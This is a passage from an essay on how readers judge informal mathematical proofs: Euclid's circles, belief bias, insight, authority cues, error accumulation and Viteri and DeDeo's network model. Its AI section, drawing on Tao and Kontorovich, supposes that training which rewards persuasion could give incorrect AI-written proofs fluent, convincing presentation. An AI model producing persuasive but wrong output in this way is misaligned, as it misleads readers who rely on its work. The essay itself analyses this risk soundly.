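One way to make a proof easier to check is to limit the amount of critical information. If an author explains that a proof works as in a familiar case except in two places, the reader can concentrate on those two. Dividing a proof into lemmas has a similar effect, since a reader can check each lemma with little else in mind.

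Authors also make errors easier to notice, often by stating a lemma more generally than they need to. A stronger claim has more possible counterexamples, so it is easier to test. Suppose a lemma states that (ab)² = a²b² in every group (a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like multiplication). The equation holds for ordinary numbers, but an algebraist knows that ab and ba differ in some groups, and the smallest of these, which has six elements, refutes the lemma.

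Avigad also recommends redundancy. If there are three independent ways to reach a result, each with a 1 in 4 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. In practice the routes may share a lemma or a mental picture, which weakens the protection. His more specific advice includes reasoning by analogy, collecting and classifying examples, and visualising. He does not measure how much any of this helps, but if he is right, readers should be less reliable in new fields, where they have few examples to test a lemma against.

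Larvor accepts nearly all of this in his 2022 paper but denies that it supports the standard view. The strategies concern relations within the informal proof rather than derivations. They help authors get from true premises to true conclusions, which critics of the standard view also want. Separate work in the foundations of mathematics establishes that someone could then formalise the result. Larvor therefore regards the list as neutral between the rival views.

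He also observes that most of the strategies would be good advice for a legal or historical argument. He admits that this is a problem for his own side too, because such general advice cannot explain why mathematics is so much more reliable than law or history. Defenders of the standard view can appeal to formal logic here, but the critics still need their own explanation.

### Whether Euclid's circles meet

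The accounts of correctness differ on Euclid's proof of the first proposition of the *Elements*, which constructs an equilateral triangle on a given line segment AB. Euclid draws one circle with centre A through B, and another with centre B through A. He then joins a point C where the circles meet to A and B. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second, so all three sides are equal.

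Anyone who draws the circles can see that they cross, but none of Euclid's five postulates guarantees it. The first three allow a geometer to join two points with a straight line, extend a line, and draw a circle with any centre and radius. The fourth states that all right angles are equal, and the fifth gives a condition under which two straight lines meet, but no postulate gives such a condition for circles.

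To see that this omission matters, consider a plane that contains only the points whose coordinates are both fractions, meaning ratios of whole numbers. Read literally, the five postulates still hold there. Let A be (0, 0) and B be (1, 0). A point on both circles has to satisfy

x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 1/2, so y² = 3/4. No fraction has 3/4 as its square, so the circles have no point in common. The third corner of an equilateral triangle on AB would have to lie on both circles, so this plane contains no such triangle. The proposition therefore cannot be proved from the stated postulates alone.

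Geometers can repair the proof by adding the principle that two circles meet if one passes through a point inside the other and a point outside it. The circle around B passes through A, which is inside the other circle, and (2, 0), which is outside it.

On the strict standard view, whether the proof is correct depends on the choice of formal system. It is incorrect if Euclid's stated postulates are the only premises, but if the background includes the principle about circles, the translation is routine and the proof is rigorous. On Avigad's looser version, the proof is correct because the repair is small. It can also be correct on the derivation-indicator view, though it is odd to suppose that Euclid's text indicated to ancient readers a derivation in a system devised two thousand years later.

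A critic such as Larvor can deny that there is a gap. On this view, seeing that the circles cross is a legitimate step performed on a diagram, as long as geometers have reliable controls on such steps. Larvor's *From Euclidean Geometry to knots and nets* (2019) gives conditions under which proofs that rely on diagrams can be rigorous. One condition concerns how easily people can draw a suitable diagram, and these two circles easily meet it because even a clumsy drawing shows them crossing.

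Defenders of the standard view can accommodate this too. Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma have built a formal system for Euclid's geometry whose rules include some inferences from the diagram, and Euclid's proof can be carried out in it much as he wrote it. Critics may answer that this concedes their point, because the designers fitted the system to a practice they already regarded as sound.

Whichever view is right, readers correctly believe that the circles Euclid had in mind, those in the plane, cross. If they make a mistake, it is to think that the postulates guarantee the crossing. The sense that the proof is valid does not distinguish these two claims. It also does not distinguish Euclid's diagram from the one in the isosceles fallacy, where readers are just as ready to see F between A and C. An accurate drawing of the triangle would show that F is not between A and C, while an accurate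 drawing of Euclid's circles would show them crossing.

An experimenter who used Euclid's proposition as a test item would have to decide whether to score its proof as correct. If it were scored as incorrect, most of the geometers who ever read it would count as having wrongly accepted it. Experiments can avoid this problem by using errors that count as errors on every account of correctness, such as the one in the isosceles fallacy. Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, recommends a pluralism in which the standard view is one good model of rigour among several, each suited to different features of rigour. This is a reasonable philosophical position, but it doesn't settle which answers an experimenter should score as right.

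### Justified belief from a flawed argument

De Toffoli's simil-proofs may contain hidden flaws even though competent judges have accepted them as proofs. On the traditional view, only a genuine proof provides mathematical justification for a theorem. De Toffoli thinks this is too strict, because diligent mathematicians sometimes go wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found an error in 1890. On the traditional view, an expert who worked carefully through Kempe's argument in 1885 had no mathematical justification for believing the theorem. De Toffoli's account allows that the expert was justified, and that Heawood's discovery removed the justification. She thinks mathematical justification serves mainly to ensure that the community can correct its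 errors, and an argument that others can examine step by step does this even if it turns out to be wrong.

De Toffoli holds that an argument justifies belief only if it meets the standards of the mathematical community it addresses, so a text that merely looks impressive does not qualify. Her account shows at most that belief in a simil-proof can be reasonable. It does not establish how likely that belief is to be true.

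### Value without formal correctness

Weatherall and Wolfson are more reluctant to say that a flawed argument can justify belief by itself, but they do think it can be valuable. They argue that formal correctness, meaning that someone could formalise the proof, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof's epistemic value, by which they mean its fitness for the roles that proofs play in mathematics.

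The sufficiency claim is easier to reject than the necessity claim. A program could produce correct derivations of pointless statements forever. Rav made a similar point with an imaginary oracle that tells mathematicians whether any statement is true. He thought it would end mathematics, because mathematicians develop new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Many defenders of the standard view would agree that they want more from a proof than correctness.

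Weatherall and Wolfson admit that the claim about necessity is subtler. They argue that a proof does not have to fit any particular formal system. Gerhard Gentzen's proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, for instance, uses a principle that goes beyond ordinary arithmetic, as Kurt Gödel's results imply it must. But they do not think anyone could exhibit an accepted proof that fits no formal system, since logicians could devise a new one for it. They also point out that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute about a proof by formalising it.

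Their third argument is that incorrect work can be more fruitful than most correct proofs. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 launched algebraic topology and contained so many errors that he wrote five supplements to it. One of his false claims was that any three-dimensional space that resembles a sphere in certain algebraic respects must be a sphere. The error led him to a counterexample and then to the Poincaré conjecture, which shaped topology for the next century. One could object that Poincaré's failed arguments were not proofs, so their value is not the value of a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that belief in a theorem ultimately needs a correct argument, but reply that justification comes from the whole process of proposing, testing and repairing arguments, to which errors contribute.

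Weatherall and Wolfson regard formal logic as a mathematical theory of how mathematicians reason, comparable to a physical theory of how planets move. When Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions, the error was in the theory. Similarly, they argue, if a sound proof did not fit the existing formal systems, logicians ought to look for a better system. Their standard for a proof is mathematical correctness, which they define as correctness in the light of unlimited further scrutiny. Euclid's first proposition fits this view well, since later geometers kept the proposition and added to the axioms.

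Weatherall and Wolfson grant that formal and mathematical correctness generally coincide, so a study of how well readers detect errors can usually judge its test proofs by either standard. Their account makes more difference to where a reader's confidence should come from. They hold that mathematicians have reason to trust a proof because of the work of creating, refining and checking it, and that without that work the text is no evidence of correctness. As a general claim this is too strong, because a reader can check the chessboard argument without knowing anything about who wrote it. It is more plausible for a proof too long for any reader to check completely. Part of the reader's confidence then rests on the assumption that the author struggled with the details and would have noticed an error, and a text produced in some other way may not support that assumption.

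## Cues that make an argument seem right

Readers of a proof see its notation, its conclusion and the author's name, and they notice how easily the text reads. Psychologists have found that cues like these affect whether people judge a claim or an argument to be correct. If a cue is equally persuasive in correct and incorrect arguments, it strengthens the sense of validity without adding evidence.

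### Ease of processing

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in material. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, tested a closely related cue, symmetry. In two experiments, participants saw additions made of dot patterns instead of numerals and quickly judged whether each sum was correct. They accepted more sums, both correct and incorrect, when the patterns were symmetrical. They seem to have treated symmetry itself as a sign that a sum was right, because if it had only made the dots easier to count, they would have accepted fewer of the incorrect sums.

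The participants had to answer quickly, so the result applies to first impressions. Someone who spends a week on a proof has time to overrule one, though probably not for every line.

Layout has a similar influence in algebra. By convention, the multiplication in a + b × c comes first, but printing it as a+b × c suggests doing the addition first. *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?* (Landy and Goldstone, 2007) reports four experiments in which people judged whether algebraic equations were valid. They were most accurate when the visual grouping agreed with the order of operations and made more errors when it conflicted, even though the grouping had no bearing on the answer.

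Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, found that both research mathematicians and successful undergraduates were more persuaded by a visual argument when text described the image. They suggest that mathematicians worry less about relying on a picture once someone has put it into words. In the isosceles fallacy, adding the false statement that F lies on the side AC would probably make the sketch more persuasive.

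### Believable conclusions

People also tend to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. In the classic study, *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students to judge whether conclusions followed from pairs of premises. One of the invalid arguments was that no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is believable but does not follow, since the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe.

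Over three experiments, the students accepted these shares of the arguments. The last column divides the two rates to give the likelihood ratio.

| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% | 1.3 |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% | 5.6 |

A student's acceptance of an argument was fairly good evidence that the argument was valid if its conclusion was unbelievable, but hardly any evidence if its conclusion was believable. This holds whatever the cause, which psychologists still dispute. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief makes people more willing to answer "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

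Wittgenstein's account also suggested that readers look harder for an error when a conclusion conflicts with something they already accept. Mathematicians expect most theorems they read about to be true, so their reading usually resembles the top row. The percentages may not apply to mathematicians reading proofs, because they come from students judging two-premise arguments.

### Moments of insight

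Sometimes the answer to a problem comes suddenly and feels certain. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, tested whether that confidence is justified. In one type of puzzle, participants saw three words, such as crab, pine and sauce, and looked for a word that combines with all of them (apple). Participants had 15 or 16 seconds to answer, and then reported whether they had found the answer by insight or by working it out.

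Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that 94% of insight answers to the word puzzles were correct, compared with 78% of the answers people had worked out. For the visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%. The odds of being correct were between four and five times higher for insight answers in both types of puzzle. However, the samples were small. According to Scientific American, the participants were college students, and one of the four experiments had 38 of them.

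Salvi and her co-authors think an insight reaches awareness only when the unconscious work behind it is complete, whereas someone working step by step can run out of time and guess. The timing of the errors supports this. In the word puzzles, 34% of answers in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late errors across the puzzles came from people working step by step. Insight's advantage may therefore come partly from the deadline, which readers of proofs do not usually face.

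*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports the same advantage in over 420 people on three word tasks. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) were between 0.66 and 0.87, which is fairly large. On the hardest task, though, insight answers were still wrong more often than right, with 38% correct against 19% of the others.

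A feeling of insight is a weaker sign of a correct answer on problems that require step-by-step deduction. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, gave riddles and logic problems to 404 students in three experiments and asked them to rate the strength of their insight from 0 to 100. One riddle asks when a lake is half covered by lilies that double in area every day and cover it completely on day 60. The answer, day 59, tends to come suddenly. On such riddles, students who reported stronger insight also got more answers right, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.50. On step-by-step problems, such as using two weighings to sort two heavy coins from two light ones, the correlations were 0.02, 0.24 and 0.19. These figures compare students rather than individual answers, but a separate analysis of individual answers also found that the link was weakest on the step-by-step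 problems. Checking a long proof is more like these problems than like the riddles.

A little evidence comes from mathematics itself. A student poster by Xiao, Yu and Beeman, *The Role of Insight in Mathematical Problem-Solving*, describes 46 undergraduates who worked on seven problems like those used in school competitions. The students were more often correct, and more confident, when they reported an insight.

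### Borrowed insight

In all of these experiments, people reached the insight through their own search for a solution. A reader is instead given the solution, and the author decides how and when to reveal it. People can also have a genuine insight about one thing and let it affect their judgement of another.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, showed with 300 participants that solving an anagram can make a statement seem truer, even though the solution is not evidence for the statement. Participants read 26 statements, half of them false, that each contained a scrambled word (Warren, 2019, *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*). One of the false statements was that the Cocos Islands are part of "idnionsea". Participants had 20 seconds to unscramble the word, and then rated how true the statement was. They gave higher ratings when they had solved the anagram,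 even for false statements, and higher ones still when they had felt an "Aha!" (d = 0.63).

The effect was smaller in a larger study that used claims that are hard to check, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, recruited two samples of 1,500 people, about a third of whom were included in the analysis of insight. On a scale from 1 to 12, the first sample rated claims that came with an insight 7.21 on average and the others 6.35 (d = 0.23). The second sample gave almost the same result.

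Participants reported their insights after they had rated the claims, so people who liked a claim might have been more willing to report one. A second experiment avoided this problem by assigning people at random to different procedures. When ten seconds passed between solving the anagram and seeing the claim, the average rating was 5.98, compared with 6.94 under the original procedure. The rating after the delay was practically the same as when people rated each claim before solving an anagram. In the delayed version, people also solved the anagram apart from the sentence it belonged to, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

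People can also feel a sudden insight about a wrong answer. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, participants saw words on a theme, then an anagram that looked like another word on that theme but had a different solution. Many of them felt an "Aha!" for the wrong word. False insights felt weaker than true ones on average, so the strength of the feeling gives some information about whether the answer is right. *The illusion of insight* (2023) reports that detailed warnings made false insights less common but did not prevent them. Knowing that a proof may be persuasive and wrong therefore only partly protects a reader.

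### The name of an expert

*The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three experiments testing whether undergraduates and research mathematicians find the same argument more persuasive when it is attributed to a named expert than when it is anonymous. In some situations, both groups did. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos propose a model in which the name matters only when the reader is already uncertain about the argument.

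Giving weight to a famous name is mostly sensible when a reader can't follow a proof. A reader who is lost on page 40 learns something from the name, because famous mathematicians are usually right, while a reader who understands why the sum of two even numbers is even learns nothing from it. But the name is the same on an expert's correct and incorrect proofs, so it does not help readers tell them apart.

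Ratings of persuasiveness are also hard to interpret. In *How persuaded are you?*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2008) identified at least five ways in which people understand that question. One person may rate their confidence in the conclusion, and another may rate whether the argument is good enough to count as a proof. An expert's name can reasonably affect the first rating but should not affect the second. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians become highly convinced by authority, and that they are sometimes not fully convinced by a proof they have read.

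### An experiment on AI-written explanations

These studies used material written by people, but Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested how well people judge answers from a large language model, GPT-5. They asked 24 working adults to judge whether the model's responses to 15 items based on a standard critical thinking test were correct. Each response was 42 to 150 words long and contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the experimenters had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning as it was.

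The table gives the acceptance rates that follow from the study's statistical model, with the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate in brackets.

| Length of response | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% (58–87%) | 0.9 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% (29–64%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 80% | 69% (51–83%) | 1.1 |

By these estimates, a participant's approval was no evidence that a short response was correct, and hardly any evidence that a long one was. Friedman and her co-authors suggest that medium-length responses may be a "sweet spot".

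The evidence for an optimal length is weak. The seven incorrect responses were divided among three lengths, with only two or three at each, so one unusually easy item could produce the whole advantage. The intervals overlap, and they may understate the uncertainty. The model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions but, as described, not for differences between participants, who each answered 15 times. Reading time also increased with length, so it is unclear which of the two mattered.

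The high false acceptance rate is more striking than the effect of length, but the type of error may partly explain it. Each wrong conclusion contradicted the sound reasoning just above it, and some participants commented on the sudden switch. Others may have approved a response because they had followed the reasoning and agreed with it. An incorrect proof, by contrast, normally has a plausible conclusion and a fault somewhere in the reasoning. No response was longer than 150 words, so the experiment cannot show how well people judge a fifty-page proof.

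### Why the cues used to work

Even if readers respond to notation, tone and reputation, informal proofs can still be reliable, partly because these cues went together with correctness in the texts that mathematicians used to read. Learning to write a proof well takes much of the same training as learning to get one right, so a weak mathematician would use notation awkwardly, spend a page on something routine and pass over the hard step without noticing it.

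Good writing can stop being evidence of correctness when proofs are machine-generated. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 80% of correct manuscripts by people are well written, but only 20% of incorrect ones are. Good writing then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of correctness. If an AI system writes 95% of both its correct and its incorrect proofs well, the ratio for its proofs is 1, and good writing is no longer evidence that they are correct. A reader who learned to trust good writing will still feel as confident as before.

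Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible writer and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". He adds that AI answers "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, makes a similar argument. He says he would not rely on a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. Mathematicians judge the reliability of human-written papers by the quality of the exposition, whether the author uses techniques in standard ways, how well the paper handles special cases, and whether the claims are plausible given known results. Kontorovich thinks these signals would not distinguish between papers from a single AI source, so a reader would have to treat them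 all with equal suspicion.

Readers can't tell which papers are faulty in a source that is right 99% of the time, even if that source is more reliable than most journals. Small error rates also add up when mathematicians build on the results, as they do over the steps of a long derivation. More capable AI systems would make fewer errors, but they would not make good writing a useful sign of correctness again.

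Kontorovich quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying he is less motivated to read a paper properly if its author was trying to produce plausible text and did not believe what it says. This fits Weatherall and Wolfson's view that mathematicians trust a proof partly because of the work that went into creating and checking it.

Neither Tao nor Kontorovich measured how much the signals have weakened. To do that, someone would have to collect correct and incorrect proofs by people and by AI systems, have readers rate only the writing, and compare how well the ratings predict correctness for the human proofs and the AI proofs.

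### Which cues survive a change of author

Clean notation, a confident tone and fluent prose are the easiest cues to fake, because a system can produce them without getting the mathematics right. Training that rewards persuasion could make them more common in incorrect proofs than in correct ones. Tao's example of emphasis is less clear-cut, because although anyone can imitate the phrase "the main difficulty is", a reader who knows the subject can check whether the step that follows is the difficult one and whether the text deals with it.

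For the same reason, Kontorovich's list seems to mix cues that should now differ in reliability. The handling of special cases is part of the mathematics, so a reader can check it directly. If a lemma fails when n = 2, the reader can find that out by trying n = 2, whoever wrote the proof. But the reader can no longer infer that an author who treats the easy special cases carefully has probably been careful with the rest.

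The plausibility of a proof's conclusion does not depend on who wrote the proof. A claimed theorem that contradicts an established one is wrong, however well an AI system presents it. But when several systems claim to prove the same theorem, their conclusions are equally plausible, so plausibility can't separate the correct proofs from the incorrect ones. The results on belief bias suggest that readers who expect the theorem to be true will accept both kinds too readily.

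An expert's name can be good evidence for a proof if the expert has checked it. But if the expert only asked an AI system for a proof and liked the result, the endorsement depends on the same cues that would have impressed any other reader. The system's name gives at most a base rate for how often its proofs are correct. Since names count most with readers who are unsure, they will probably have the most influence on how readers judge proofs that few people can follow.

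A feeling of insight is still a partly reliable cue. An AI system can explain a true and beautiful idea well enough to give the reader a genuine insight, then make a mistake in a dull estimate ten pages later. The insight is good evidence only about the idea. Waiting before giving a verdict may help readers keep the idea and the estimate separate, as the delay seemed to do in the anagram experiment, though ten seconds may not be enough for a proof.

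Readers get the most robust evidence from checks they do themselves, such as testing a lemma on an example or rebuilding a step without looking at the text. Mathematicians sometimes accept an invalid proof even after checking it, but the result of such a check depends more directly on the mathematics than an impression of competence does.

Readers may also learn new cues that suit AI writing, such as that a certain system's proofs become vague just where the argument fails. Such a cue might not work for the system's next version. Readers had much longer to learn which signs to trust in manuscripts by human authors. Those signs are now less reliable even in papers with a human name on them, because a weak mathematician can ask an AI system to rewrite a bad proof in good style.

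## What length does to confidence in an argument

Mathematicians are close to certain of some theorems whose proofs run to hundreds of pages. Yet it seems that confidence should fall as arguments get longer. Testing a lemma or rebuilding a step takes time, and a long proof has many steps to check. Even careful readers occasionally misjudge a step, and over enough steps they will probably do so at least once. Either mathematicians are overconfident about these theorems or this reasoning leaves something out.

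### Hume on long calculations

David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argues that people never have more than a probability that their mathematical results are right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people sometimes make mistakes in applying them.
2. Anyone who reaches a result should therefore also consider how often their reasoning has gone right and wrong in the past.
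3. That record supports only a probability, which is lower for people who have made many mistakes and for intricate problems.
4. So a person's assurance of any mathematical result is only a probability.

Hume uses the example of a merchant's accounts to argue that even the simplest sum is only probable. Nobody would claim more than probability for the total of a long column of figures. But one can shorten the column one number at a time until only two are left, and at no point does probability turn into certainty. Besides, if each single addition were certain, the total would be certain too.

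Someone who never makes a mistake on a single addition could still get a long column wrong, because they could lose their place or forget a running total. For the same reason, a reader's error rate on isolated steps of a proof may understate their error rate on the same steps in the middle of a long argument.

Hume then adds an argument that would apply even to a one-line proof, because it concerns people's assessments of themselves. After judging how reliable their reasoning is, people should ask how reliable that judgement is, and so on without end. He thinks each new doubt removes some confidence until none is left. This argument is much weaker than the one from length. Someone who puts their own accuracy at 99% may be as likely to have guessed too low as too high, and then doubting the estimate gives no reason to lower it. Even if each doubt did lower confidence, losses of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%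 and so on would never take it below 98.8%. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

Hume knew that nobody loses all belief in this way. He thought that doubts about doubts become strained and faint, and that conviction from any subtle reasoning shrinks with the effort needed to follow it. If so, length weakens the sense of validity by tiring readers, not by making them calculate the chance of an error. A long proof that reads easily would still convince them, even if it were as likely to contain an error as a laborious one.

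Hume also noticed how people guard against mistakes. Mathematicians grow more confident in a proof each time they go over it, more confident still when their friends approve of it, and most confident when scholars in general do. Merchants rely on the structure of their accounts as well as on the accountant's skill. Hume was probably thinking of double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction twice so that the totals have to agree.

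### The arithmetic of accumulating errors

The modern version of the argument leaves out the regress and keeps the long column of figures. Suppose that each step a reader accepts has a probability ε of being wrong, that errors are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the proof. If the proof has n steps, the probability that it is correct is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
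|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To keep the same confidence in a proof ten times as long, a reader has to make a tenth as many errors per step. In *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, Viteri and DeDeo (2022) note that even at an error rate of 0.1% per step, a proof with more than about 700 steps is probably wrong.

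The rate ε depends on the author and the reader. Suppose an author gets one step in 100 wrong, and a reader accepts every correct step and a tenth of the wrong ones. Then about one in 1,000 accepted steps is wrong. The next table applies this to whole proofs, which the reader accepts only after accepting every step.

| Steps | Proofs that are correct (base rate) | False acceptance rate | Probability that an accepted proof is correct |
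|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.6% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 6.1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.008% | 36% |

This reader's verdict tracks correctness better in longer proofs, because a long incorrect proof contains more errors and the reader needs to catch only one to reject it. Confidence in the accepted proofs still falls with length, because correct proofs become rare faster than the reader's verdict improves.

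The bottom row is unrealistic, since this reader would reject all but about one in 8,400 of the long proofs. Authors normally recheck their work and fix most of their errors before anyone else sees it. If one error survives, the false acceptance rate is 10% whether the manuscript has 10 steps or 1,000, provided the reader stays equally alert throughout. The table therefore understates the risk from a long proof with a single well-hidden error.

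### Whether errors are independent

Errors often cluster. A reader who misunderstands a definition may misjudge every step that uses it. Suppose a reader misjudges one step in 1,000 on average, and every misjudgment comes from a misunderstanding that affects ten steps. Over 1,000 steps the reader has 0.1 misunderstandings on average, so the probability of having none is about 90%, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. For a given error rate, clustering makes a long proof more likely to contain no errors.

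Clustering also makes rechecking less useful. If a reader misses an error 10% of the time and a second reading is independent of the first, the chance of missing it twice is 1%. But a reader who misunderstood a definition the first time will probably misunderstand it again. Colleagues may have learned the same habits of thought from the same textbooks, so they can miss the error too. Hume's mathematician grows more confident with every rereading and every friend's approval, but that confidence is justified only to the extent that those checks could have exposed an error.

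Counting steps is also misleading because some are much riskier than others. If a proof has 990 routine steps, each with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, and ten hard steps, each with an error rate of 1 in 50, the probability that all 1,000 are right is about 81%. Halving the error rate on the hard steps raises it to about 90%, while halving it on the routine steps makes almost no difference. A reader who can tell which steps are hard can check a long proof fairly reliably by spending most of their time on those.

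### Whether every error is fatal

Authors can repair many of the errors that readers find. The mathematics magazine Plus recounts that checkers found a gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that he took another year to get around it. But after Heawood found the error in Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem, nobody proved the theorem for another 86 years.

Suppose only one undetected error in twenty is beyond repair. A 1,000-step proof with an error rate of 0.1% per step then has a 95% chance of containing no irreparable error, but only a 37% chance of being correct as written. The 95% figure matters more to someone deciding whether to build on the theorem, and the 37% figure to someone checking whether this text proves it. Mathematicians who say they are sure of a long proof may well mean that it has no irreparable error.

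An error also does less damage if the proof reaches the same point by another route. An early version of Viteri and DeDeo's paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), compares a single line of 2k steps with two independent lines of k steps, either of which would be enough. The probabilities of failure are

1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ for the single line, and (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)² for the two lines.

With an error rate of 0.1% and k = 50, the single line fails 9.5% of the time, while the two shorter lines fail together only 0.24% of the time. As with Avigad's three routes to a result, the benefit shrinks if the lines share a lemma. Most proofs don't establish their theorem twice, but many use the same claim in several places and connect their parts in more than one way.

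### A network in place of a chain

Viteri and DeDeo model what such connections might do to a reader's beliefs. They treat a proof as a network of claims, with links joining each claim to those used to derive it. Belief in one claim can increase belief in a linked claim in either direction. Accepting a claim's premises makes a reader more inclined to accept the claim, which is the deductive direction. Accepting one of its consequences has the same effect, which Viteri and DeDeo call abduction. For example, nobody needs Whitehead and Russell's proof that 1 + 1 = 2 to believe it, but deriving such an obvious truth makes their axioms more credible. Abduction is part of how the reader evaluates the proof, which itself still runs only from axioms to theorem.

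At any moment, the reader in the model either believes or disbelieves each claim. If sᵢ is +1 when the reader believes claim i and −1 when they do not, each overall pattern of belief has a probability proportional to

exp(β Σ sᵢsⱼ),

where the sum covers all linked pairs. Pairs that agree increase the sum and pairs that disagree reduce it, so the reader tends towards patterns in which linked claims agree. The tendency is stronger when β is larger. Physicists call this the Ising model and use it to study magnets. (Viteri and DeDeo describe the two values as one and zero, but their rule for revising beliefs treats agreement in disbelief the same as agreement in belief, which corresponds to +1 and −1.) The error rate on a single link is

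ε = 1 / (1 + e²ᵝ).

An error rate of 10% corresponds to e²ᵝ = 9, and one of 1% to e²ᵝ = 99.

The simulated reader revises one claim at a time by comparing it with its neighbours, meaning its premises and its direct consequences. If a change of mind would bring the claim into line with most of its neighbours, the reader always makes it. Otherwise the reader makes it with probability

e⁻²ᵝᴰ / (1 + e⁻²ᵝᴰ),

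where D is the number of neighbours that agree with the claim's current status minus the number that disagree. Suppose the reader believes a claim, one of its two premises and one of its two consequences. Then D is 0, and the reader drops the claim with probability one half. If the reader believes three of the four neighbours, D is 2, and at an error rate of 10% the probability falls to 1 in 82.

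In the main simulations, the reader starts with a 0.75 probability of believing each claim, which represents a mildly charitable reader. The reader then makes ten times as many revisions as there are claims. The final degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time the reader believes it.

### The jump to near-certainty

One claim's influence on another fades along any single path between them. At an error rate of 10%, each link passes on about 80% of the influence, so a chain of ten links passes on about 11%. In a network, however, the number of separate paths between two claims can increase with the distance between them. If it increases by a quarter with each extra link, the growth roughly cancels the loss (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and claims can affect each other at any distance. As a result, belief in the whole proof jumps from uncertainty to near-certainty when the error rate falls past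 a critical value. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition. It cannot happen in a simple chain, which has only one path between any two claims.

To see whether real proofs have enough paths, Viteri and DeDeo analysed 48 proofs that mathematicians had built with the proof assistant Coq, from the Pythagorean theorem to the four-colour theorem. They also made five networks by hand from human texts, such as Wiles's proof and Euclid's *Elements*. A typical claim in these networks depends on only a few others, but some claims support hundreds of others. The number of claims that use a given claim roughly follows a power law with an exponent near 2, meaning that claims used ten times as often are about a hundredth as common. Viteri and DeDeo think this pattern arises because authors reuse earlier results, and parts of them, for new purposes.

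In the three proofs they plot in detail, the jump comes at an error rate of roughly 10%. The table shows the final belief in the theorem at an error rate of 1%. For comparison, the last column gives the chain formula's result if every claim in the network were a link in one chain.

| Network | Claims | Belief in the theorem | Chain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (Coq) | 28,984 | over 99.9% | almost 0 |
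| Four-colour theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | 98.9% | almost 0 |
| Method for finding greatest common divisors (Coq) | 10,792 | 93.2% | almost 0 |
| Euclid's *Elements* (original text) | 475 | over 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 94.1% | 24% |

Belief ends above 99.9% in 21 of the 48 Coq proofs. It ends lower in Wiles's proof, partly because he wrote for experts and did not cite common lemmas every time he used them, so the recorded network has few links. Readers work at a level of detail between Wiles's text and a Coq file. The Coq version of Euclid has almost 400 claims for each one he numbered.

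Confidence in deduction and confidence in abduction have to be balanced. In the four-colour network, with a deductive error rate of 10%, belief in the theorem rises above 90% as the reader's confidence in abduction grows, starts to fall when that confidence reaches about 99%, and is below 90% again at 99.99%. At that level, the reader trusts their reaction to the conclusion so much that any doubt about it spreads to the axioms, and no deduction can restore the belief. Too much confidence in deduction is also a problem, because a passing doubt about an early step then undermines everything built on it.

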